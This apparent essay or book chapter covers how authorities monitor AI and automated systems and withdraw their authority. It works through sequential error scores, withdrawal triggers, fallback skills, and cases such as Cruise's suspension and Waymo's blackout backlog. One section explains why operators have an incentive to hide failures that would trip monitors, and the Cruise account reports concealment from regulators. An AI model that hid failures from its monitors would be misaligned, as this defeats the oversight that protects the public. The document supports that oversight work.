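Suppose an AI system raises the battery's output at the wrong moment, overloads a line and cuts power to a town. The vendor built the system, the utility set its limits, an operator was on duty, and a reliability coordinator may have approved the arrangement. The software is not a legal person and has no money, so one or more of these parties will have to take responsibility for the outage.

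The American regulator normally holds the registered company responsible for breaking a reliability standard. Mondaq treats it as an open question whether a company faces the same enforcement when an AI system's decision causes the violation as when a person's does. But NERC can penalise unintentional violations, so a company is unlikely to escape a penalty by blaming its software. The size of the penalty depends on such things as the company's record and whether it reported itself, cooperated, and had a compliance programme. Good logs and regular audits should therefore help the company, although the logs may also prove the violation.

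The people who lost power would have to go to court. Mondaq outlines three possible claims. They could sue the vendor for a defective product, sue the power company for negligent testing and supervision, or argue that letting AI control safety-critical equipment is so dangerous that the company is liable even if it was careful. The third claim is the most ambitious, since courts usually reserve it for activities such as blasting. Negligence is more familiar, but the claimants would have to show what a careful company would have done, and no settled standard exists for AI on a grid. A rule like PRC-012-2 would help them, because a company that skipped a required test would find it hard to claim it had been careful.

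Even a strong lawsuit may not win any compensation. Ordinary business insurance may exclude losses caused by AI, according to Mondaq. In many American states, utilities' terms of service limit their liability for power cuts, and the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the grid operator ERCOT has sovereign immunity. Governments often have similar protection for policy decisions in an epidemic. Where courts can offer so little, keeping operators careful depends more on audits and penalties.

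European victims will find it somewhat easier to sue vendors. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. Individuals must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury or loss, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. A vendor that has deleted its old versions and logs may therefore have trouble defending itself.

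Lawmakers are also starting to reject software as an excuse for breaking the law. In October 2026, New York City proposed rules that would bar businesses from avoiding responsibility for unlawful conduct by blaming technology, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* (2026). The rules concern customer service, but the same principle would suit power grids.

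Responsibility should also follow what each person could control. An operator who has to approve hundreds of recommendations a shift cannot check them all properly, so it would be unfair to blame her for the few that turn out to be wrong. The manager who gave her that workload had more choice. When a system acts alone, the officials who set its limits should answer for those limits, the vendor for defects in the software, and the operator for responding to alarms. An agency can name each of them in the document that grants the system its authority. When several companies own parts of one remedial action scheme, PRC-012-2 requires each to show that it took part in the analysis, repairs and tests, so none can claim it thought another owner was doing the work.

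## Detecting failure and withdrawing authority

An audit may show that a system has started to fail, but the failures will continue until someone takes away its power to decide. Withdrawal of authority can be partial. An operator who has lost confidence in the 20-megawatt battery's controller could choose among four degrees:

- a narrower envelope, in which the controller still acts alone but only with 5 megawatts, or only in calm weather
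- a return to human approval of every action
- advice only, in which the controller shows forecasts and operators write the orders
- shutdown, in which the fallback does all the work

The milder degrees of withdrawal keep more of the benefit but don't repair the fault. Cutting the limit to 5 megawatts, for example, only reduces the damage a faulty controller can do.

A system can also warrant less authority even if it hasn't changed or made a mistake. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading program that its owners tested in ordinary markets. If a severe disruption hits the market, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply, so the program should be limited to making smaller trades, making trades with human approval, or only recommending them. A grid operator could likewise reduce a controller's authority when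 forecasters expect a worse storm than any in its trial.

Withdrawing a system's authority must also stop the orders it has already queued. If an official suspends the clinic-testing system at 10 p.m., the next day's shipment orders may already be in a queue that runs at midnight. Shajari proposes numbering each version of a system's authority and stamping that number on every order. The number changes whenever the authority does, and the last checkpoint before the action rejects any order with an old number. Shajari tested this only in simulated trading, but it is a simple precaution.

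### Triggers fixed in advance

A withdrawal trigger is a measured event or threshold at which a system loses authority. It is written down in advance because people who rely on a system can nearly always explain why its latest failure was a special case. A written trigger also protects the official who has to act on it, since she is following a rule rather than accusing a colleague or vendor.

Common errors call for counting, while a single dangerous event should be enough by itself. Triggers for the battery might look like this (the numbers are invented):

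| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The local limit blocks two commands in a month | The controller may use only 5 megawatts |
| The running error score passes its alarm line | Operators approve every action |
| The frequency meter disagrees with a neighbouring utility's for an hour | Advice only |
| A command gets past the local limit, or nobody can explain a gap in the log | Shutdown |

### A running likelihood ratio

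Sequential monitoring of the error score in the table avoids two problems. An operator who waits for a fixed sample of 1,000 decisions may let a bad system run for months. One who applies an ordinary test every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the basic sequential method in the 1940s for inspecting wartime production.

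Suppose an agency tolerates an error rate of 1% and wants an alarm if the rate has risen to 4%. The score starts at 1. After each decision, the agency multiplies it by the probability of that outcome at a 4% error rate, divided by its probability at 1%. An error multiplies the score by 0.04/0.01, or 4, and a success multiplies it by 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97. After e errors and c successes,

score = 4ᵉ × (0.96/0.99)ᶜ

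If a system makes three errors in its first 20 decisions, its score is 64 × 0.593, or about 38. This is above an alarm line of 20, so the system loses authority. The score means this record would be 38 times as likely from a system with a 4% error rate as from one with a 1% rate. The odds that the system is bad also depend on how likely a fault was to begin with, so the score alone doesn't mean they are 38 to 1.

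The chance of a false alarm stays below 5% however long monitoring continues. At a true error rate of 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × (0.96/0.99) = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1

The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. Even if he stops when he reaches $20, his average holding cannot exceed $1, so at most one gambler in 20 can ever reach $20. Mathematicians call this Ville's inequality. If the true error rate is below 1%, the average multiplier is below 1 and false alarms are even rarer.

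A system with a true error rate of 4% will trigger the alarm after 116 to 169 decisions on average, or roughly two weeks at ten a day, having made about five or six errors. The alarm is much less reliable for smaller problems. A system with a 2% error rate makes twice as many errors as the agency tolerates, yet it has about a one-in-three chance of never triggering the alarm, because its successes lower the score slightly faster than its errors raise it. The agency can fix this by keeping a second score for an error rate of 2% and using the average of the two. The chance of a false alarm stays below 5%, and the average score will catch the 2% system within about 1,100 decisions on average.

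A long good record delays the alarm. After 1,000 decisions with ten errors, the score is less than one in ten million, and if the error rate then rose to 4%, the alarm would take about 750 more decisions to trigger. A common remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The 5% guarantee then no longer holds, because a system that runs indefinitely will eventually have an unlucky streak. But with an alarm line of 10,000, false alarms come at least 10,000 decisions apart on average, or about 2.7 years at ten decisions a day. Detecting a real deterioration takes about three times as long with that line as with a line of 20.

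The guarantee also assumes that the chance of an error on the next decision is at most 1% whatever has happened so far. As with the rule of three, errors that share a cause break this assumption. One faulty meter that spoils three decisions in an afternoon raises the score 64-fold. The agency could instead count days with at least one error and set a tolerated rate for such days.

### Late and missing outcomes

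A battery controller's mistakes may show up in seconds, but a bad allocation of tests may take two weeks to appear in the case figures. At ten decisions a day, a system with a 4% error rate would make 140 more decisions in that time, about six of them wrong. The formula cannot shorten this delay, so the agency can only give the system less authority while it waits for the case figures, or monitor a faster indicator alongside them, such as how often officials reject a plan.

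Outcomes that nobody ever sees are worse. If half of a system's errors stay hidden and the agency counts them as successes, an error rate of 4% looks like 2%, which may never trigger the alarm. The agency should leave unknown outcomes out of the score, but the score is then accurate only if the unknown cases resemble the known ones. They often don't. For example, a district that gets few tests will also report few infections.

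The best remedy is to check a random sample of decisions thoroughly, as the reserve of random tests does for clinics. But if the agency checks only one decision in 20, the alarm needs 20 times as many decisions to go off. At ten decisions a day, it would take eight to eleven months to go off for a system with a 4% error rate. An agency that cannot check more than that should not grant the system much authority in the first place.

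### Stricter rules for restoring authority

If an agency restored authority as soon as the score dropped back below 20, the system could lose and regain its authority every few weeks. Getting there from 38 would take only 21 correct decisions in a row, which a system with a 4% error rate would achieve 42% of the time.

It would be better to restart the score at 1, have people approve every action, and restore authority only when the score falls to 1/20. This takes 98 decisions if all are correct, and each error adds about 45 more. By the gambler's argument in reverse, a system that still has a 4% error rate has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. A properly repaired system with a 1% error rate would need about 180 decisions on average.

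The consequences of a mistake also favour a stricter test, for the same reason that a person had to restart the building-cooling system after it lost control. The agency should also find out why the system failed, because a fault that appears only in storms could easily stay hidden through 98 decisions in calm weather.

### Google Flu Trends

Organisations have withdrawn systems without any such rule. Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. According to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, Google compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's figures and kept the 45 that matched them best. The first reports put its accuracy against those figures at 97%. Its estimates came out a week or two before the CDC's.

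*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the system then failed twice at important moments. In 2009 it missed the first American wave of the H1N1 flu pandemic, a clear case of distribution shift. In the winter of 2012–13 it greatly overestimated illness and placed the peak three weeks late. An early warning one or two weeks ahead of the official figures is little help if it misplaces the peak by three weeks. One explanation for the overestimate is that news coverage of flu led healthy people to search for it.

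Google rebuilt the Flu Trends model after each failure. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) evaluated the September 2009 version, which used data from the start of the pandemic. Three of the four researchers worked at Google and the fourth at CDC. Google did not update the model again until 2013, according to *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework*, although the overestimates had begun in 2011.

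Outsiders could check Google Flu Trends' estimates but not the model that produced them. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten years of estimates with weekly public-health surveillance. But Google never published the full list of searches the model used, so a health department could not tell which ones had caused errors or whether an update had removed them. Google also kept changing its search engine, which could alter what people typed even while the flu model stayed the same. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

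Google may not have needed to shut Flu Trends down completely. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected its estimates with a second model that used the previous three weeks of official and Google figures. This reduced the error by 44% over five flu seasons and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the incomplete official figures available at the time. Kandula and Shaman made these corrections years later, when they knew which failures to correct, but their result suggests that Google could have kept the searches as one source among several. A weekly comparison with the CDC's figures would have been enough to trigger a withdrawal of authority, because accurate figures always arrived within a few weeks. Google appears to have had no public rule of this kind.

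### The withdrawn COVID-19 forecasts

CDC began posting forecasts of COVID-19 cases in August 2020. Each week, dozens of teams from universities, companies and government submitted forecasts to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them into an ensemble by taking the median. CDC posted the ensemble's forecasts for the country and each state up to four weeks ahead.

Each forecast came with a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the true number of cases 95% of the time, so anyone can evaluate the forecasts by counting how often it does. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) did this for about 9.7 million forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. They also compared each team's forecasts with those of a simple baseline, which predicted the same number of cases as the week before, with a range based on past changes.

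Only seven of 22 teams beat the simple rule on state forecasts. The ensemble did beat it, but its ranges were much too narrow when cases were changing fast. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of its ranges for states and territories contained the true figure even one week ahead. The same happened as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. Teams generally predicted too few cases while an epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. They were most likely to forecast a rise when cases were at their peak.

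Decision-makers need forecasts most at these turning points. In a quiet month, last week's figure is a reasonable guide, so a forecast adds little. An average over the whole period would therefore have made the forecasts look more useful than they were.

CDC itself evaluated the forecasts as they came in and decided to withdraw them because they failed repeatedly. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* dates the withdrawal to 22 December 2021. The last set CDC posted was the least accurate. In most places, the true number of cases fell outside the forecast range at every horizon from one to four weeks. CDC deserves credit for acting on its own measurements, and many of its staff helped write the evaluation that Lopez and colleagues published.

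Still, more than a year passed between the first serious failure and the withdrawal. A running score could have triggered an alarm sooner. If the score compares a tolerated miss rate of 5% with an alarm rate of 20%, each miss multiplies it by 4 and each hit by about 0.84, so three misses in the first nine weeks are enough to pass the alarm threshold of 20. If a state's one-week ranges missed half the time, the alarm would be triggered after five to seven weeks on average. Had the failures of November 2020 continued at that rate, CDC could have withdrawn the forecasts for many states by early January 2021, then restored them if they passed a stricter test.

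CDC withdrew only the case forecasts. Forecasts of deaths had been more reliable, partly because reported cases gave early warning of deaths, while nothing comparable gave early warning of cases. An agency can more easily withdraw authority for one use if it granted authority for each use separately.

Both withdrawals caused little disruption because the systems only gave advice. CDC could stop posting a forecast and officials would still have the reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Nobody had to take over a decision at short notice. The public lost some early warning, but a forecast that fails as a wave begins may do more harm than having no forecast if people trust it.

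### California's suspension of Cruise

A more expensive withdrawal took place in California, where Cruise ran driverless taxis on public roads. Companies there move through three permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), first to test with a safety driver, then to test without one, and finally to deploy to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately regulates passenger services. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. The city wanted tougher conditions for advancing and had asked the commission to set safety requirements before allowing further expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

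On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. It was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars, so their record contained no examples of how they behaved after injuring a pedestrian.

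The next morning, Cruise met several agencies. Over 100 Cruise employees had already received information that the car had dragged the woman, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the commission. In the DMV meeting, Cruise tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but a poor internet connection probably interrupted it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's representatives had planned to let the video "speak for itself". The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting.

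On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds: two concerned danger from the vehicles or their testing, one concerned misrepresentation of safety information, and one concerned acts or omissions that made testing an unreasonable risk. The DMV therefore acted on both the accident and Cruise's failure to disclose information. None of the grounds set a numerical threshold, so the DMV had to use its judgement, which took three weeks.

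Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it moved to a lower level of authority but did not lose all of it. The suspension had no end date. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the accident, show that it had tested its changes, and explain why it had not shared the complete data at first. It made sense to require all three, because repairing the software would not have made the company's reports more reliable.

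The software was the easier part to fix. Cruise had already paused its driverless cars nationwide when it reported a recall of 950 driving systems on 2 November and said it had an update that would have kept the car still after the collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors, its main owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

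Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Cruise and General Motors had commissioned the report, and the firm did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The law firm's finding was based on the evidence it had reviewed by January 2024, so it should not be treated as conclusive about the company's honesty.

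California has since added more steps between full permission and suspension. The California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) proposed temporary restrictions on a company's fleet, hours or area, which the department could lift once data showed the company had fixed the problem. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the final rules on 28 April, which include restrictions on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The rules also require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Milder sanctions are useful partly because a regulator can impose them sooner, when it suspects a problem but cannot yet justify closing a service.

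### The incentive to hide failures

A trigger gives the operator of a useful system a reason to hide the events that would set it off. Suppose a company would lose $2 million if its system lost its authority, and a hidden failure has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered. Hiding the failure is cheaper on average unless the penalty for concealment, added to the $2 million loss, is more than $18 million. If the chance of discovery is one in two, a penalty of just over $2 million is enough. Few regulators can impose the larger penalty, so it is usually more practical to make discovery likely.

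The DMV depended on Cruise to show it the video. If an independent recorder had automatically sent the DMV the footage and the car's movements, the interrupted video call would have mattered much less. Daily copies of the logs would similarly reduce dependence on the operators of grid controllers and health systems. People are also more likely to report problems the logs miss if an honest report leads only to tighter limits on the system, while concealment gets it shut down.

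### Pressure during a crisis

A regulator who knows about a failure may still hesitate to act. On the morning of the suspension, Vogt called the DMV's director and, in his words, tried to "buy us more time". A public agency may have to resist similar appeals from its own staff. If the clinic-testing system's score passes 20 during a surge, half the planning team may be ill, and the rest will want to keep the software running.

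If a surge has raised the system's error rate from 1% to 4%, it may also have raised the error rate of tired officials to 8%, and withdrawing authority would then double the number of errors. An agency with enough staff can check for this by comparing the system with its fallback on a random sample of cases. Without that comparison, people will tend to assume that the method they are using is better.

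A workable compromise is to let the trigger act automatically but allow the head of the agency to overrule it in writing for 48 hours, provided she gives her reasons and tells the outside auditor. This leaves room for judgement, but it puts the burden on the person who wants to keep a failing system, who could not do so simply by postponing a meeting.

### Expiry dates

Time limits on authority, such as the battery's four hours and the clinic system's two weeks, apply the same principle when no alarm has sounded. Lawmakers set similar limits on emergency powers during the pandemic.

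The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 set most of its temporary powers to expire after two years. Ministers had to report on the powers every two months, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. If it had voted no, ministers would have had 21 days to end them. England's first lockdown regulations required the health secretary to review the restrictions at least every 21 days.

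The Commons approved the powers at every vote. Members had to accept or reject them together, so they could not keep the changes to sick pay and drop the powers to detain people who might be infectious. In the United States, a public health emergency declaration lasts 90 days unless the health secretary renews it, and successive secretaries renewed the COVID-19 declaration for more than three years. Most of those renewals came while the emergency was still going on, so they were not necessarily mistakes. But a deadline only forces someone to make a decision, and renewing can become a habit, just as approving a machine's recommendations can.

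An agency could make it harder to renew a system's authority out of habit by requiring recent evidence at every renewal, deciding on each power separately, and giving those decisions to someone who does not run the system. The renewal form might list the number of errors since the last renewal, the number of unknown outcomes and the current score. If the agency lacks these figures, it should not renew.

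The length of the term should depend on how fast conditions change and how soon results arrive. Four hours suits the battery, but a two-week term for clinic tests may end before anyone knows how the last allocation worked. The agency could keep the two-week term and base each renewal on the previous term's results. A term can also expire at a bad moment, such as during a storm. When it does, operators should approve the system's decisions if they are available. Otherwise, the battery should follow the fixed rule that raises its output as frequency falls.

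## Taking the work back: fallback, skills and harm that cannot be undone

When a system loses its authority, someone else has to take over its work, and the effects of its past decisions remain. People who call a delegation reversible may therefore mean that they can remove the system's authority, that they can go back to the earlier way of working, or that they can undo what the system has done.

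### Three kinds of reversibility

Each kind can exist without the others, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Authority removed | Earlier method restored | Effects undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program disconnects the wrong line. Operators switch the program off and reconnect the line within minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A program sends vaccine to the wrong region. Officials take over the planning, but people there have already had the doses | Yes | Yes | No |
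| An agency switches off its clinic-testing program and moves the tests back, but its planners have left | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operators correct each bad order by hand, but only the vendor can switch the program off | No | No | Yes |

Removing authority is easiest when a tolerable alternative is already running. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred the driverless-taxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered a closed construction zone, and the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The taxis kept running on surface streets, so most passengers could presumably still make their trips, though more slowly. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already made corrections after similar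 incidents in May. The ban will last until the company shows that its new corrections work.

The effects of a decision can become harder to undo in stages. An agency can redirect a vaccine shipment for months while it stays frozen. Under the storage rules for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in mid-2021, thawed vials lasted about a month in a refrigerator, and staff had to use a diluted vial within six hours. Once a nurse has injected a dose, it cannot go to anyone else. Some effects of a power cut are also easier to undo than others. Operators can restore supply, and a utility can pay for spoiled food, but *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the blackout of August 2003 caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City.

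### What the earlier method needs

To resume the work, an agency needs people who can do it, procedures that match present conditions, data in a form people can read, and drills to test whether these work together. Suppose the clinic-testing program has run for two years. The officials' old spreadsheet lists clinics that have closed, laboratories send their results straight to the program, and one of the two people who used to write the plans has retired. The agency can switch the program off immediately, but it may then need weeks to produce a competent plan.

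The power industry already drills for the loss of a control centre. NERC's standard EOP-008 requires operators to plan to switch to backup facilities within two hours. Every year they must time the switch and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours. A drill of that length would expose a missing password or a failed data link, but it would reveal little about how staff cope on the third day of an outage. An agency could test its fallback for an AI system in the same way.

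Ukraine's power companies had to return to manual operation without warning in December 2015, when attackers used the companies' own control systems to cut off about 225,000 customers. According to an analysis by the SANS Institute and the American power industry's information-sharing centre (2016), the companies sent crews to substations and restored power by hand within several hours. They could do so because the substations still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

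### The ironies of automation

Staff are the hardest of these requirements to maintain, because people lose skills they do not use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew largely on industrial process control. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts nobody knows how to automate. They also expect people to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

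This arrangement leaves the operator less able to take over. Manual skills decline without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched a machine for years may no longer be good at running the process by hand. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators in some plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency handover leaves no time for this. People also cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Finally, an automatic controller may compensate for a growing fault until it no longer can, so the operator takes over when the fault is at its worst.

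Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Under staged delegation, a system is given more authority because it has performed well, but that good performance also leaves the people who would replace it with less practice and weaker skills.

### Measured loss of skill

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas at the end of 2021. The 19 experienced doctors then used AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

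The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% range 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. If exposure to AI caused the whole drop, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients they examined without AI.

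The study does not establish that cause, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it in the first. Trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. But doctors becoming less careful could also explain that figure.

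Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have lost the habit of close attention rather than the skill itself, and attention might return within days. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test everyone without it, and keep testing them to measure how quickly they recovered.

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft and read instruments, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This second finding is more worrying for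 control rooms, because an operator's work consists almost entirely of mental tasks.

But fine control can also suffer. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since pilots were not randomly assigned to them. No comparable measurement of skill loss among grid operators appears to have been published.

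### Practice on the job and in simulators

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, and using simulators where this was impractical. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly asked airlines to promote manual flying when conditions were suitable. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. The evidence that regular practice preserves skill is therefore mostly indirect and comes from comparisons such as the one between long-haul and short-haul pilots.

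Staff can use simulators to practise for emergencies that nobody would create on purpose, but this works only if the exercises vary. Casner and colleagues gave 18 pilots emergencies they had trained for in another 747 simulator experiment, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). The pilots did well when the emergencies were presented as they had been in training, and much less consistently when they came unexpectedly. In a small trial, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had trained with varied, unpredictable scenarios handled a surprise better than those who had trained with predictable ones. An agency that runs the same drill every spring may therefore be teaching its staff little beyond that drill.

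Manual practice also costs money. Suppose ten operators take turns at one desk in 12-hour shifts, and the battery controller saves $400 a day. If the operators work without the controller one day in 20, the grid loses about $7,300 a year, and each operator gets about 44 hours of practice in three or four full shifts. If they work without it for one hour in every shift, the grid loses about $12,200 a year, but each operator gets 73 hours of practice spread over 73 shifts. The second plan probably keeps their skills sharper.

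Choosing the manual periods at random would also provide an ongoing comparison of the controller with the people who would replace it. But most of those periods will fall in calm weather, and practising by hand in a storm would endanger customers, so operators still need simulators for storms.

### The San Francisco power cut

Skilled staff are of little use if too much work reaches them at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a sudden surge in requests created a backlog. The company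 had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, but the company had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

In the timeline Waymo (2026) gave state regulators, traffic signals began to fail around noon but caused its cars little trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, and some had ordinary causes such as traffic.

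*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The agency warns that its records cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars.

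Reports of problem cars were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension removed the cars' authority to take passengers but did not clear them from the streets. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a city hearing in March 2026, reports that workers had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo said at the hearing that a surge in requests had slowed both its hotline and its remote answers to cars. The hotline was meant to be the backup when a car got stuck, but it failed at the same time as the remote assistance.

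Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also reports that mobile service failed and cars lost contact with the company. Waymo's filing does not list this as a cause. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff would struggle to clear such a jam if they handled each car separately, because they might have to move the cars in a particular order.

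There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. An auditor reviewing near misses could have asked then what would happen in a larger emergency.

### Correlated handover

The San Francisco outage is an example of correlated handover, in which one event makes many systems need human help at the same time. A fallback that can easily handle separate failures may then be far too small. The average number of people needed is

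people = N × r × h

where N is the number of systems, r is how often each one needs help, and h is how long a person takes to give it.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that no company told the Senate how often its cars need help, so the rates here are assumptions. If each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, an average of 25 assistants are busy at a time, so 70 are more than enough.

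Now suppose 800 of the cars are in a blackout. Each would request help every ten minutes if answers came promptly, and each answer takes an assistant a minute because the streets are confusing. These cars need 80 assistants and the other 2,200 still need 18, so the company is 28 short. If the other cars keep their 18 assistants, a car in the blackout waits about five and a half minutes for each answer, and nearly 300 cars are stopped in the queue at any moment. Halving the blackout cars' requests would reduce the total need to 58 assistants and end the chronic shortage without hiring.

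Waymo chose to reduce the requests. Its product director explained in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, that the company can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there do not need to contact remote staff at dark signals. The company also receives an automatic alert when such requests surge. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage alone. But the change gives the cars more authority in an emergency by removing a human check, and a mistaken message about a blackout could now affect every car in the area at once.

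A grid operator could face a larger surge. Suppose 100 battery controllers each hand over to a person once every ten days, and each handover takes 15 minutes. One operator on each shift can manage that, since it adds up to two and a half hours of work a day. If one disturbance pushes all 100 controllers outside their operating envelopes, they hand over at once, creating 25 hours of work. Finishing it in half an hour would take 50 people. No control room would keep 50 people waiting for an event that might happen once in several years, so most of the batteries need an automatic fallback, such as the fixed rule that raises output when frequency falls.

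Other vehicle companies described their precautions to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked about remote assistance. Aurora (2026) said its trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. Zoox said it puts fewer robotaxis on the road when its remote staff are overstretched. Zoox's method is particularly useful for staged delegation because it ties the number of systems in use to the number of people available to take over.

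An agency should also test whether staff can handle a surge in requests before it allows a fleet to grow. Waymo told Markey that an outside auditor had examined its remote assistance in 2025, including training and daily operations, and found that it followed industry best practice. That finding is consistent with what happened in December, because staff can handle each request well and still be too few for a surge. San Francisco's agencies have asked for emergency plans that scale with the size of a fleet and for joint exercises to test them.

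In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of Waymo's service after the company described its procedures for major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. Commission staff ruled the objection out of scope because the DMV decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. A written procedure is useful, but an exercise with several hundred simultaneous requests would be much better evidence.

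### The value of waiting

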